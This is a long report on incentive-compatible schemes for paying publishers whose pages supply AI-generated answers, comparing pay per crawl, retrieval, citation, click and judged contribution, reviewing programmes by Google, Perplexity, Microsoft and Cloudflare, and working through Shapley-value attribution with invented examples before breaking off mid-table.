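# Incentive-compatible schemes for paying the sources behind AI-generated answers

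## How AI answers use sources, and what a payment scheme must do

An answer engine is an AI system that retrieves documents for a question and writes an answer from them. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of many of its search pages, work this way, and so do ChatGPT's search feature and Perplexity. The documents are published by others, including newspapers, reference sites, companies, hobbyists and many spammers. This report calls these publishers producers, and the company that runs the engine the operator. For nearly thirty years, search companies sent producers readers rather than money. Answer engines send fewer readers, and some operators have started to pay producers.

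Dividing the money among sources is hard because producers will respond to whatever rule the operator picks. If the operator pays per citation, some people will write pages just to collect citations, and others will repeatedly question the engine to generate them. A scheme is incentive compatible when each party does best for itself by behaving as the scheme intends. How close a scheme can come to that standard depends a good deal on how the engine handles pages.

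### One question, from crawl to click

Suppose someone asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, an example from Google's guide for website owners. Long before the question, a program called a crawler fetched gardening pages from across the web, and its operator stored their contents in a searchable index. Google's AI features can show a page only if it is in Google's index and eligible to appear in ordinary search results with a snippet.

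When the question arrives, the model writes several related queries, for instance one about the best herbicides and one about removing weeds without chemicals. Google calls this query fan-out. The operator then uses its ordinary search ranking to fetch pages for each query. The retrieval log is the operator's record of which documents it fetched for which question.

The engine next places material from some of those pages in the model's context, the text that the model reads before it writes. In *MAXSHAPLEY*, a proposal for crediting sources, Patel, Zhou and Fanti (2025) write this step as a = Ψ(q, S), where the language model Ψ takes a question q and an ordered list of sources S and produces an answer a. A source here can be a whole document, a passage or a snippet.

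Finally, the engine attaches citations, which the reader may click. These citations are a poor guide to what the model used. Operators usually get them by instructing the model to add them, and Patel and colleagues point to research that found them unreliable and easy to manipulate. Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, list some of their errors: an engine may cite a page that merely cites the original, credit a page with something it does not contain, or make up a source. Citations can therefore omit pages that shaped an answer and include pages that did not.

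An operator could base payment on a count of any of these steps, but the counts can differ widely. Conroy notes in *Making AI search smarter*, a post for the network company Cloudflare, that a crawler may fetch a page once for an engine that then cites it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly for an engine that never uses it. Cloudflare's data suggest that more than half of the crawling by well-behaved bots goes to pages that have not changed since the last visit. Retrieval counts can also be high because an AI agent may search dozens of times to answer one question.

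### The visit that no longer happens

Before AI-generated answers, readers' visits earned producers money through advertising or subscriptions. Visits also roughly measured how much a page was worth to readers, so nobody had to calculate each producer's share.

The best-known evidence that the bargain has weakened is *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis of browsing by 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview. People clicked a search result in 8% of visits to pages with an overview, against 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a source cited in the overview in 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview and 16% of pages without one.

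These findings are associations, and Chapekis and colleagues make no causal claim. Longer queries and questions trigger overviews more often, and people who enter them may click less anyway, though the gap remained after controlling for the form of the query and each panelist's habits. The result pages were collected in April, after the browsing had taken place, so some searches may have been misclassified as having or lacking an overview.

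Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, ran an experiment to test whether AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside websites. They recruited 1,065 Americans who use Google in Chrome on a desktop computer, and had them install a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the remaining results up. A control group saw Google as usual. On searches that triggered an overview, about 42% of all searches, the control group made 0.38 clicks per search to outside websites and the group without overviews made 0.61. On the remaining searches the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

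Those figures come from the April version of the paper. Agarwal and Sen have since revised them slightly, to a 39.8% loss of clicks and a 34.5% rise in searches without any click. In absolute terms, Radsch's *No Cure Without Evidence?* (2026) gives the share of searches ending without a click as 73% with an overview and 54% without one. Citations inside the overview supplied only 7 or 8% of outbound clicks. At the revised figure of 0.37 clicks per search, that is about one citation click for every 35 to 40 searches. Clicks on advertisements did not change, nor did the number of searches. The steady advertising clicks matter as much for payment as the lost visits, because they suggest that the operator went on earning from these searches while producers earned less.

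The participants were fairly active desktop users who had agreed to take part, and two weeks is a short period. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, found a much smaller effect in a very different setting. They compared search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to the same articles in German and French, before and after Google made overviews standard in the United States in May 2024. English traffic fell by 5.45% relative to German and 4.82% relative to French, a loss they estimate at roughly 100 million visits a month.

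The two results are closer than they look. Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, and only some searches there showed an overview. If overviews cut clicks by 40% on 40% of US searches, Wikipedia's total loss is about 6%. Using Pew's 18% for the share of searches brings it down to 3%, although the factual questions that lead people to Wikipedia probably trigger more overviews than the average search. Not every site loses. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention work by Zhang and colleagues in which commenting on Reddit, one of the sites that overviews cite most, increased after exposure to overviews.

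Google disputes this picture. Its *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks* (2025) described total clicks to websites as "relatively stable" from one year to the next. Total clicks could stay stable while clicks per search fell if people searched more, but Agarwal and Sen saw no increase in searching. They also found no sign of better clicks, as visitors who reached a website stayed as long, and left as quickly, with overviews as without. Publishers report worse results than Google does. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites a survey by the trade body Digital Content Next in which the median premium publisher's referrals from Google search were 10% lower over eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier.

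Since the start of December 2026, Google has shown website owners how many clicks its AI features send them. Google says half of the sites that appear daily in those features get a higher click rate there than in search overall. Wilson-Beales (2026), in *Google has revealed its AI click data. Here’s what I found*, checked a handful of sites and found that most had a lower rate, though the sample was not representative. Schwartz (2026), in *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad*, pooled figures from about ten sites and found some 250,000 clicks from 165 million appearances in AI features, a rate of 0.15%. One site accounts for 93% of those appearances, and without it the rate is closer to 0.7%. Individual sites ranged from 0.09% to 4.74%. These figures don't measure how many visits the AI features displaced, because they count only the clicks that happened.

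Sadeddine and colleagues describe how producers who get neither readers nor money could publish less, or publish worse material, leaving answer engines short of the sources they depend on. Money would help, but Agarwal and Sen point out that visits also let publishers win subscribers and learn about their audience, and a payment per citation does neither.

### Retrieved pages and training data

A producer's work can reach an answer by two routes. The engine may retrieve the page when someone asks the question, or the developer may have trained the model on the page months or years earlier, so that the model's parameters retain something of it. The routes have separate controls. OpenAI lets a website admit its search crawler, OAI-SearchBot, while refusing GPTBot, which collects training text, although if a site allows both, OpenAI may use a single crawl for both purposes. Google announced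 in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that it was testing a switch that lets owners decide whether their sites appear in its AI search features and help to ground the answers there.

Payment schemes for AI answers deal mainly with retrieved sources because the system logs which documents it retrieves, and the list for any one answer is short. An operator can remove one document, rerun the question and see what changes. Training-data attribution, which estimates how much a training document influenced an output, has to treat every document in an enormous collection as a candidate.

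Training and retrieval can overlap, because a model may already have learned what a retrieved page contains. In the most direct calculation Patel and colleagues describe, the operator scores the answer the model writes without sources, then credits the sources only with the improvement on that score. A producer could fairly complain that if the model learned a fact from the producer's own page during training, the page earns nothing when the engine retrieves it.

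### Turning records into payments

A payment scheme is a rule that turns records into a payment for each producer. The records might be a month's crawls, retrievals, citations or clicks, or attribution scores, which measure how much one source contributed to one answer. A few large publishers have negotiated contracts instead. Sadeddine and colleagues cite an estimate of $250 million over five years for News Corp's deal with OpenAI. But nobody expects every blog and local paper to negotiate with every operator, so they need a rule. Music and film platforms already pay rights holders by use, but they know which song or film they played, whereas an answer engine's operator knows only which pages the model was given.

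One requirement for such a rule is budget balance, meaning that the payments add up exactly to the money available. Some natural rules fail it. Suppose an operator pays each source according to how much worse the answer gets without it. If two pages contain the same fact, removing either one changes almost nothing, so both get almost nothing and the money for that fact stays unspent. Balance also has a drawback, because when the total is fixed, a dollar paid to a cheat comes out of other producers' shares while the operator's costs stay the same.

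The rule should also pay sources for what they contribute. At a minimum, a source that never improves any answer should get nothing, and two sources that would improve every answer equally should get equal amounts. The Shapley value, a source's average added value over all the orders in which the sources could have been added, has both properties.

A payment scheme must also resist manipulation. It is incentive-compatible if each party earns at least as much, after costs, by behaving honestly as it could by doing anything else. The strong form requires this whatever the others do, while a weaker form requires it only when the others are honest too. Because costs count, a trick that brings in $10 and costs $12 is harmless, so an operator can sometimes protect a scheme by making cheating expensive, even when the payment formula rewards it.

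Finally, the payments must be practical to compute. Computing the Shapley value exactly, without special shortcuts, requires a score for every subset of the sources. Ten sources have 1,024 subsets and twenty have more than a million, and each score may require a language model to write a new answer and another model to grade it. Patel and colleagues consider this infeasible for a search product that has to respond quickly.

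Producers, users and the operator could each prevent a scheme from meeting these demands. Producers can copy one another, rewrite pages to attract citations, or publish under several names. Users, or programs posing as users, can send questions to trigger payments, a problem music streaming has had for years. The operator chooses what the engine retrieves, instructs the model how to cite, and keeps the records that determine everyone's payment. Google's new click reports show why control of the records matters. An AI Overview can contain a box of news headlines as well as cited sources, and Wilson-Beales could not establish from Google's help pages whether the reports count clicks on those headlines. The ambiguity is now a nuisance for analysts, but if Google paid by the click, it would affect payments, and only Google could resolve it.

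### A pool and an answer

Two small invented cases are enough to put rules of this kind to work.

**Example 1** is a pool, a sum that the operator divides among producers each period. An operator has 1,000 subscribers, each paying $5 a month. It keeps 20% of the $5,000 and divides the remaining $4,000 among producers. Each subscriber's questions trigger 40 paid citations a month, for a total of 40,000. The subscribers start out identical so that if one begins to behave oddly, any change in the payments must come from that subscriber.

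In **Example 2**, a single answer to the lawn question makes two points of equal weight, one about when to spread weed killer and one about how high to set the mower. The engine retrieved three sources, A, B and C. Following the method of Patel and colleagues, a language model scores how well each source supports each point, here on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Source | Support for point 1 | Support for point 2 |
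|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 |

C is the only source that supports the second point, so its claim to payment is fairly simple. A and B both support the first point, but A supports it better, so the answer loses nothing if B is removed while A is there. If the engine had missed A, though, B would have been its only source for that point, and reasonable payment rules differ on how much B should receive for that.

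## Payment by crawl, retrieval and citation counts

An operator that wants to pay by counting has to choose an event to count and decide what each one is worth. It can set a fixed price, in which case its bill rises with use. Or it can set aside a pool and divide it by the pro-rata rule, under which a producer's share of the money equals its share of the counts:

payment to producer *i* = (*c*ᵢ ÷ *C*) × *P*

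Here *c*ᵢ is the producer's count for the period, *C* is the sum of every producer's count, and *P* is the pool. In Example 1 the pool is $4,000 and the total is 40,000 citations, so each citation earns 10 cents and a site with 1,000 citations collects $100. The payments always add up to *P*, so the rule is budget-balanced, but a producer's income depends on everyone else's counts. If citations of other sites rise until the total reaches 80,000, the same 1,000 citations earn $50.

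Prebid.org, which maintains widely used open-source software for auctioning advertising space, published a guide in November 2026 to four models for AI companies to pay publishers. Rijo (2026) summarises it in *Prebid maps 4 AI payment models for publishers, from $0.001 a page*. Under pay per access, an AI company pays for each page its crawler fetches. Under pay per use, it pays for a particular permitted use, such as summarising or displaying a page. Under revenue share, it shares part of its revenue among publishers according to its own measure of each one's contribution. Under a direct deal, it contracts with the publisher without an intermediary.

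Direct deals need no counting, and the largest pay up to $50 million a year, but most go to the biggest publishing groups. They may also be getting rarer. *AI answers run on a library nobody is paying for* (Pachal, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian media consultant who considers the market for deals with model makers effectively closed, and mentions a publishing executive who told a meeting in London that talks had all but stopped. Producers without a contract depend on some kind of count or an operator's judgement for payment.

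### Crawls

In July 2025 Cloudflare, whose network sits in front of more than 20% of websites, launched Pay Per Crawl, which lets site owners choose whether to let each crawler in free, charge it or block it. According to PPC Land, Cloudflare responds to a crawler that has to pay with the web's status code 402, "Payment Required", which had been largely unused. If the crawler's owner is willing to pay, the crawler sends an authenticated request that signals this and gets the page. Cloudflare then bills the AI company and pays the site. Since August 2025 owners have also been able to include their prices and licence terms in the 402 message.

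Cloudflare's system has a minimum price of $0.001 a page, and site owners can vary the price by content. Cloudflare has not published its cut or named the crawlers that pay, and the Prebid guide still describes the system as a closed beta. Amazon Web Services offers a similar charge per request, which AI companies pay in stablecoins, digital tokens pegged to a currency. The start-up TollBit also sells a system for charging crawlers and says more than 7,000 publisher sites have installed it.

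Crawls have an advantage over most of the other events because the producer's own server records them. The producer can therefore check each charge against its logs without relying on the buyer's reports.

Under payment by crawl, a company that keeps a copy of a page pays once, however many answers it later serves from the copy. Some companies already resell pages. Exa, which crawls the web and sells the results to AI developers, charges $1 for every 1,000 pages of full text, according to Pachal. That is $0.001 a page, the same as Cloudflare's minimum. A reseller that bought a page once at the minimum and sold the copy a thousand times at Exa's rate would pay the producer $0.001 and take in $1.

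A per-fetch fee also gives operators a reason to crawl less, which would cut the pointless repeat visits that Cloudflare complains about. But for a page that changes every hour, the fee rewards them for answering from an old copy.

A crawl may have nothing to do with AI-generated answers. According to Cloudflare figures reported by PPC Land, training accounted for nearly 80% of crawling by AI bots in September 2025, search for 18% and user-triggered fetches for 2%. If AI companies paid for every crawl in those proportions, most of the money would be for training data.

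The count also leaves out crawlers that don't identify themselves, and these will not offer to pay. People Inc., which owns *People* and Investopedia, sees tens of thousands of distinct bots a day and blocks all but 38 of them. A *Financial Times* executive told the London meeting that one trial account had tried to open about a million articles in eight hours from 700,000 internet addresses.

TollBit's co-founder Toshit Panigrahi concluded that a flat fee for crawling "does not work at all", as Digiday reported in *WTF is pay per ‘demonstrated’ value in AI content licensing?*. TollBit now lets sites set different prices by publication time, page, directory and keyword. One publishing executive said timing matters because AI agents swarm an annual feature in its first 24 hours, and a day later nobody would pay much for it. These finer prices track demand better, but sites still charge per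 fetch, so a site is paid only once for a copy that is used in a thousand answers.

### Search appearances and retrieved pages

In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that it would start turning Pay Per Crawl into Pay Per Use, and named Ceramic.ai and You.com as partners in the first experiments. The change would base payment on uses of the content instead of crawls.

Ceramic runs a search service for AI systems and pays producers who opt in whenever their content appears in its search results. It also promises them reports on the queries that led to each appearance, the page and snippet it showed, and their average position. Conroy presents this as payment for use, but content can appear in the results without being used. If an agent asks Ceramic for ten results and the model reads two, Ceramic pays for all ten under the rule as Conroy describes it. Agents that search repeatedly can also push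 the count well above the number of questions people ask. Ceramic records the appearances itself, and a producer can't confirm them from its own logs, because nobody visits its site when a search service shows a stored snippet.

You.com lets an agent buy a specific piece of premium content when it needs it, with no prior commitment. The countable event is a purchase, which both buyer and seller know about, but only the buyer knows what the agent did with the piece afterwards. Cloudflare's announcement gave no prices for either partner, and the programme was still in beta in late October 2026. Lara Cohen, who runs Cloudflare's media partnerships, told Pachal that the company is working towards a system that would alert publishers when a buyer wants their content and let them accept, decline or negotiate.

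Google also records how often a site appears in AI Overviews and AI Mode, its conversational search feature. Its *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced separate figures for these appearances, which had previously been mixed into its general search figures. The first version of the reports left out clicks, although Search Engine Journal noted that whether anyone clicked through had been the main open question in measuring AI search for over a year. Google does not pay sites based on these counts. Under a separate programme, it pays more than 5,500 European publications for displaying press content in search, including in AI features. Erickson's *Google’s ongoing commitment to supporting the information ecosystem* lists this programme among Google's existing news partnerships.

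Retrieval into the model's context is a step closer to the answer than crawling. The operator logs retrievals, but outsiders normally can't see the log. Payment at this step can work well under easy conditions, as it does at O'Reilly Media, a technical publisher. Its tool O'Reilly Answers retrieves passages from the company's own subscription library, and the company pays royalties to authors whose work the answers draw on. Tim O'Reilly set out the idea in *How to Fix "AI's Original Sin"* (2024). The conditions are easy because one company runs the engine, holds the contracts and pays the authors, and spammers can't simply add pages to the library. An engine that searches the open web has none of these advantages.

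Only about 15% of the pages ChatGPT retrieves from the open web end up in its final answers, according to a study of more than 548,000 pages by the marketing-software company AirOps, cited by Pachal. If an operator split a payment pool by retrievals, roughly 85% of the money would go to pages that the reader never sees named. Pachal rightly warns against treating those pages as worthless, since a page can shape an answer without appearing in it. But some of them surely were useless, and they would earn as much per retrieval as the page that supplied the answer.

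The operator also decides how many pages to retrieve. If it fetches fifty candidates for each question instead of ten, and the pool stays the same, each retrieval earns a fifth as much, even for a page that supplied the whole answer.

### Citations

Users can see citations, unlike crawls and retrievals, so citations seem the natural thing to pay for. Perplexity's first publisher programme, built in 2024, put advertisements beside answers and gave a publisher part of the revenue when an answer cited its work. The operator records the citations. A producer can check a few by asking the engine questions, but it can't see the answers other people received.

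The fairness of paying sources by citation count depends on whether the citations match the sources the model used, and researchers have found several kinds of mismatch.

Payment by citation count can miss sources that a model uses without credit. Strauss, Yang, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, analysed about 14,000 conversations from LMArena, a public site where people compare AI models. They compared the relevant pages that models with web search visited with the pages they cited. Google's Gemini gave no clickable citation in 92% of its answers. Perplexity's Sonar visited about ten relevant pages per query and cited three or four. The gap for OpenAI's GPT-4o appeared tiny, but Strauss and colleagues attribute this to the limited logs that OpenAI disclosed. Any measurement that relies on the operator's records could be distorted in the same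 way.

They also estimated how many more citations a model gives for each additional relevant page it visits. On identical queries, the figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 depending on the model. The operator's choice of model and search settings, which is unrelated to the producers' work, can therefore change the number of paid citations by more than a factor of two. This changes only the price of each citation if producers share a fixed pool, but it changes the total they receive if the price per citation is fixed.

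Some sources go uncredited more often than others. Pachal reports that Ahrefs, which sells search data to marketers, examined 1.4 million prompts and found that ChatGPT relies heavily on Reddit to understand a topic but rarely credits it. Ahrefs and AirOps both sell products to people who want more citations, but I see no obvious reason why that would bias a comparison of retrieved and cited pages.

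A second mismatch is that some citations do not support the sentences they follow. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, had people check the answers of four early engines. Citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to. Those engines are now very old. In a larger test of later systems, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (European Broadcasting Union and BBC, 2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries graded more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. The systems of December 2026 are much stronger and probably cite more accurately.

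A model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then cite a page that supports the sentence but contributed nothing to it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls this post-rationalisation and describes an experiment to detect it, in which up to 57% of citations did not reflect real reliance on the cited document. Such citations still help readers verify claims, but paying for them rewards pages that did not contribute to the sentence. Checking whether a page supports a sentence will not reveal whether the model relied on it.

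Citations also change between answers to the same query. *AI Overviews Change Every 2 Days* (Ahrefs, 2025) repeatedly recorded the overviews for about 43,000 search terms over a month. Nearly half of the cited pages changed from one version of an overview to the next, while the meaning of the text stayed much the same. Some of that turnover reflects new pages and changed rankings, but I suspect much of it comes from the engine choosing differently among pages that would serve equally well.

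Variation of this kind hurts small producers most. Suppose a page has an even chance of being cited whenever a relevant question comes up. Across 1,000 such questions it can expect 500 citations, give or take about 16 (3%). Across ten questions it can expect five, give or take 1.6 (more than 30%). A small site's income is therefore much less predictable than a large site's, although both earn the right amount on average.

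Averaging doesn't correct the other errors. If an engine habitually uses forum posts but cites newspapers, or credits the site that republished a story instead of the one that reported it, asking more questions only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong payment. Digiday also warned that payment by citation could favour the big brands that already dominate AI answers. Once citations earn money, producers will rewrite their pages to attract them.

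### Clicks and agent actions

The operator and the producer each have a record of a click on a citation, so they can check their records against each other. But paying by the click keeps the old bargain, in which producers earn only from visits. It gives nothing to the producer who needs payment most, the one whose page answered the question so completely that nobody visited it.

An agent action is newer and harder to define. An AI agent may open pages, compare products or fill in forms for a user who never looks at the sites involved. Perplexity pays for such actions under Comet Plus, a subscription it announced in August 2025 and tied to its web browser, Comet. Digiday's *How Perplexity’s new revenue model works* lists three occasions for payment: a person visits a publisher's site in Comet, a search answer in Comet cites the publisher, or Comet's assistant uses the publisher's content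 to complete a task. Perplexity's example of such a task is an assistant scanning a user's calendar and suggesting articles relevant to the day's meetings, according to Engadget's *Perplexity has cooked up a new way to pay publishers*. This is a loose use of the word "action", since the user may never open the articles.

Comet Plus costs $5 a month and is included in Perplexity's more expensive Pro and Max plans. Perplexity set aside an initial $42.5 million for publishers. It keeps 20% of the revenue to cover computing and gives publishers the other 80%, but reports differ on which revenue is shared. Digiday reports that publishers receive 80% of a pool of revenue from all three subscriptions. Axios' *Perplexity says it will give publishers 80% cut* reports that money from all three plans funds the initial pool, and that publishers later receive 80% of Comet Plus subscriptions alone. Engadget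 and MediaPost's *Perplexity Stops Accepting New Advertisers* also apply the 80% to Comet Plus. The narrower reading is more plausible, because few companies would give away 80% of all their subscription income.

At $5 a month, each subscriber generates $4 a month for publishers. Matching the $42.5 million pool would take about 885,000 paying subscribers for a full year. Perplexity declined to tell Digiday how many people used Comet a month after launch.

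Axios reports that each publisher's cut depends on the volume of traffic its content drives, which amounts to a pro-rata rule. With several kinds of event, though, the operator first has to convert them into one count:

*c*ᵢ = *w*₁ × visits + *w*₂ × citations + *w*₃ × agent actions

The weights *w* set the value of each event relative to the others. When Digiday asked Jessica Chan, who ran Perplexity's publisher partnerships, whether some kinds of use count for more, she said the details would be "very specific to our partners" and indicated that the question was on the right track. She had told Axios that Perplexity was offering "more of a transparent payment for participation."

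### One page, six counts

**Example 3** shows how much the choice of event and weight matters. It uses the $4,000 monthly pool from Example 1 and supposes that the subscribers are gardeners. Page X is a guide to lawn weeds that the operator's crawler fetched once and answers cited 1,000 times. Page Y is a local weather page that the crawler fetched 300 times. The model often reads the forecast before advising anyone to spray, but never cites it. I invented the monthly totals, but chose them so that the engine cites 16% of the pages it retrieves and users click on 0.7% of citations, close to the figures that AirOps and Schwartz found.

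| Event counted | Who records it | Total for the month | Page X: count and payment | Page Y: count and payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | Producer's server, crawler's owner | 20,000 | 1: $0.20 | 300: $60.00 |
| Appearance in search results | Search company | 500,000 | 2,000: $16.00 | 5,000: $40.00 |
| Retrieval into context | Operator | 250,000 | 1,500: $24.00 | 2,000: $32.00 |
| Citation | Operator; each user sees their own | 40,000 | 1,000: $100.00 | 0: $0 |
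| Click | Operator, producer's server | 280 | 2: $28.57 | 0: $0 |
| Agent action | Operator | 4,000 | 10: $10.00 | 60: $60.00 |

For the same month, page X earns either 20 cents or $100 depending on what is counted, and page Y earns $60 under one count and nothing under another. If each crawl were paid at Cloudflare's minimum price instead of from a pool, X would earn a tenth of a cent and Y 30 cents.

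An operator could also base payments on a mix of visits, citations and agent actions, as Perplexity does. If all three count equally, X earns about $91 and Y about $5. If one agent action counts as much as 20 citations, each page earns about $40. Either weighting might be reasonable, but a publisher who sees only the monthly payment could not tell which one the operator had used or whether it had changed since last month.

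None of these payments establishes what Y deserves, which depends on what the model would have said without the forecast. Y contributed a great deal if the model would have told people to spray in the rain, but little if it would have told them to check the weather. Measuring that contribution requires judging the answer itself, and two large companies have started basing payments on such judgements.

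### Payment for judged contribution

Google's payment scheme, the AI contribution pilot, covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and the Gemini app. It runs through Search Console, where website owners already see their search statistics. *Google Search Console Testing Paying Publishers For Use Of Content In AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the help document that participants receive. Pages earn money when they contribute "significantly" to an AI-generated response, and Google counts only contributions made while web content can still influence what the model writes. It does not count pages it uses afterwards to confirm a fact or add a link.

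This is a better definition than a count of citations. With it, the largest operator also in effect admits that some of the links in its answers are added after the text is written and so cannot show where the text came from. A site can therefore appear in an overview, see the impression in its Search Console report and earn nothing. In Example 3, page X would lose all its payment if Google had added its thousand links after writing the answers, while the weather page might qualify without being cited.

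Payment depends mostly on what "significantly" means, which Google has not explained to participants. Even an honestly applied threshold can produce odd results. If ten sources each supply a tenth of an answer, all of them might fall below the threshold, and none would be paid. In Example 2, source C would presumably qualify, but the word "significant" alone doesn't settle whether B should earn anything.

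Participants in Google's pay-per-value licensing program see a monthly earnings figure and some history. Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Google rolls out pay-per-value AI licensing program to publishers*, found no further detail on how Google calculates the payments, and one source called the system "quite black box". Google told them the program was an early-stage learning pilot. Hiding the formula makes it harder for producers to game, but it also prevents them from auditing the payer, which is a problem of the operator's own incentives.

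Microsoft announced its Publisher Content Marketplace in February 2026. Publishers set licence terms, and AI companies choose content for particular uses. In *Building Toward a Sustainable Content Economy for the Agentic Web* (2026), Microsoft promises payment "on delivered value" and usage reports. It had designed the marketplace with the Associated Press, Condé Nast, People Inc. and other US publishers, tested it in its Copilot assistant, and begun to bring in Yahoo as a buyer. Pachal still described it as a test in October.

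Microsoft has found it difficult to price content by its value. Paul Bannister of Raptive, a company that manages advertising for independent publishers, told Digiday that a payment based on value should reflect both what the content added to the answer and what the question was worth to the platform. Content used to answer a question about investments would then earn more than content used to answer one about the most popular Pokémon. Bannister considers this the best model and the most complicated. Nikhil Kolar, a Microsoft AI vice president, called the pricing "extremely complex" and said that buyers can't predict their bills if every item and every use has its own price. Simpler prices would, like a plain count, miss some differences in value.

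ProRata, a start-up whose answer engine is called Gist, keeps half of the revenue and shares the other half among publishers, a split it has made public. It divides the publishers' half using its own attribution software, which estimates what percentage of each answer came from each source. Publishers therefore know their combined share in principle, but still have to trust ProRata's percentages.

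### What the programmes have paid

Google's pilot has the most useful payout figures, which were leaked. The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews* first reported the payments in September 2026, and Rijo (2026) gives the amounts in *Google pays about 100 publishers for AI answers, some under $1,000*. One publisher that joined early earns more than $1 million a year, while a later entrant had collected roughly $50,000 to $60,000. Several smaller sites had received less than $1,000 over several months, and for several small and midsize sites the payments came to less than 0.1% of advertising revenue.

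That 0.1% cannot be an average for the whole programme, as some coverage reported. If $1 million were 0.1% of the top earner's advertising revenue, that revenue would be $1 billion a year, but The Information reported that the payment was a meaningful share of the publisher's income. Sites on niche subjects with devoted readers, such as anime and gaming, tend to do better. Several large publishers have refused to join, hoping for a better offer. Payments vary from month to month without explanation, and some recipients told The Information that they had no idea how Google calculated them.

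Perplexity has paid publishers, but nobody outside the company knows how much. Chan told Digiday that cheques had gone out under the older advertising programme, but conceded that the sum was "not a humongous number yet". It is unlikely to grow, because the publishers' share came from advertising and Perplexity is winding that down by the end of 2026. Campaign Asia's *Perplexity pulls the plug on ads, citing trust concerns for AI* reports this from the *Financial Times*. Digiday could not establish how much money publishers were receiving from Comet Plus. Two publishing executives had yet to meet anyone from Perplexity about the details, and others said the company did not answer their messages. Perplexity's publisher partnerships team consisted of one person.

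The terms and partners are known for Cloudflare and Microsoft, but the payment totals are not. Rijo calculates that a million paid fetches at Cloudflare's minimum price would bring a site $1,000, before Cloudflare takes its undisclosed share. Several of the small sites in Google's pilot earned less than that in several months.

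## Payment by Shapley value

Google, Microsoft and ProRata say they pay, or will pay, for what a source contributes to an answer, but none has published a formula. Researchers have proposed one that anybody can check. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from a joint effort among the participants, and since 2025 several groups have applied it to the sources behind AI-generated text.

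### Sources as players in a game

In game theory, a cooperative game consists of a set of players and a value for every group of players. For an answer engine, the players are the *m* sources the engine retrieved for a question. The value *U*(*I*) is the quality of the answer the engine could write from the group of sources *I* alone, and the empty group has value zero.

Example 2 has three sources, A, B and C, so seven groups need a value. Suppose a group's value is the best support any member gives to each point, averaged over the two points.

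| Sources available | Best support for point 1 | Best support for point 2 | Value of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.8 | 0.40 |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |
| B and C | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 |
| A, B and C | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

B adds 0.30 to a group without A and nothing to a group with A, so its contribution depends on which sources are already there. Sources have no natural order, so Shapley's solution averages over every possible order. In each order, the sources arrive one at a time, and each earns the increase in value that it brings. B arrives before A in three of the six orders and earns 0.30, and it earns nothing in the other three, so its average is 0.15. A earns 0.45 if it arrives before B and 0.15 if it arrives after, which averages 0.30. C earns 0.40 in every order. The three averages add up to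 0.85, the value of the full answer.

For any number of sources, the Shapley value of source *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |*I*|! × (*m* − |*I*| − 1)! ÷ *m*! ] × [ *U*(*I* with *i* added) − *U*(*I*) ]

The sum runs over every group *I* that leaves out source *i*, and |*I*| is the number of sources in it. The first bracket is the share of all arrival orders in which exactly the members of *I* come before *i*. The second bracket is what *i* adds to the group.

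To use this formula, the operator needs the value of every group. Each source can be in a group or out of it, so *m* sources form 2ᵐ groups, and each additional source doubles the work. *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) describes the calculation as feasible only for small numbers of documents. It also warns against simplifying it by treating documents as independent, because documents fetched for the same question usually overlap.

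The case for paying by this formula rests on four properties, or axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The shares add up to the value of the answer written from all the sources. This is budget balance, applied to scores.
- **Symmetry.** Two sources that would add the same amount to every group get the same share.
- **Null player.** A source that adds nothing to any group gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** If the value of a game is the sum of the values of two smaller games, each source's share is the sum of its shares in those two. An operator can therefore score questions separately and add up the month.

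The Shapley value is the only rule with all four properties. An operator that accepts these properties must use it to divide the credit, but still has to choose *U*.

### Leaving out one source at a time

A cheaper method, leave-one-out scoring, gives each source the amount by which the answer gets worse without it:

φᵢ = *U*(all sources) − *U*(all sources except *i*)

This takes only *m* + 1 evaluations. In Example 2 it gives A 0.15, B nothing and C 0.40. The total is 0.55, so 0.30 of the answer's value is not paid out. B gets nothing because A already covers B's point, and A gets only its advantage over B.

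Leave-one-out payments can also add up to too much. Patel and colleagues use the question of which government post was held by the woman who played Corliss Archer in the film *Kiss and Tell*. One source might show that the actress was Shirley Temple, and another that Temple became the US Chief of Protocol. If the answer is worthless without both facts, leave-one-out credits each source with the answer's full value, so the operator would owe twice that value. The Shapley value gives each source half.

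An operator could rescale the scores to match its budget, but it would still underpay sources that overlap. In Example 1 an answer with three citations brings in 30 cents for its sources. The three rules would divide the 30 cents as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal pay per citation | 10.0¢ | 10.0¢ | 10.0¢ |
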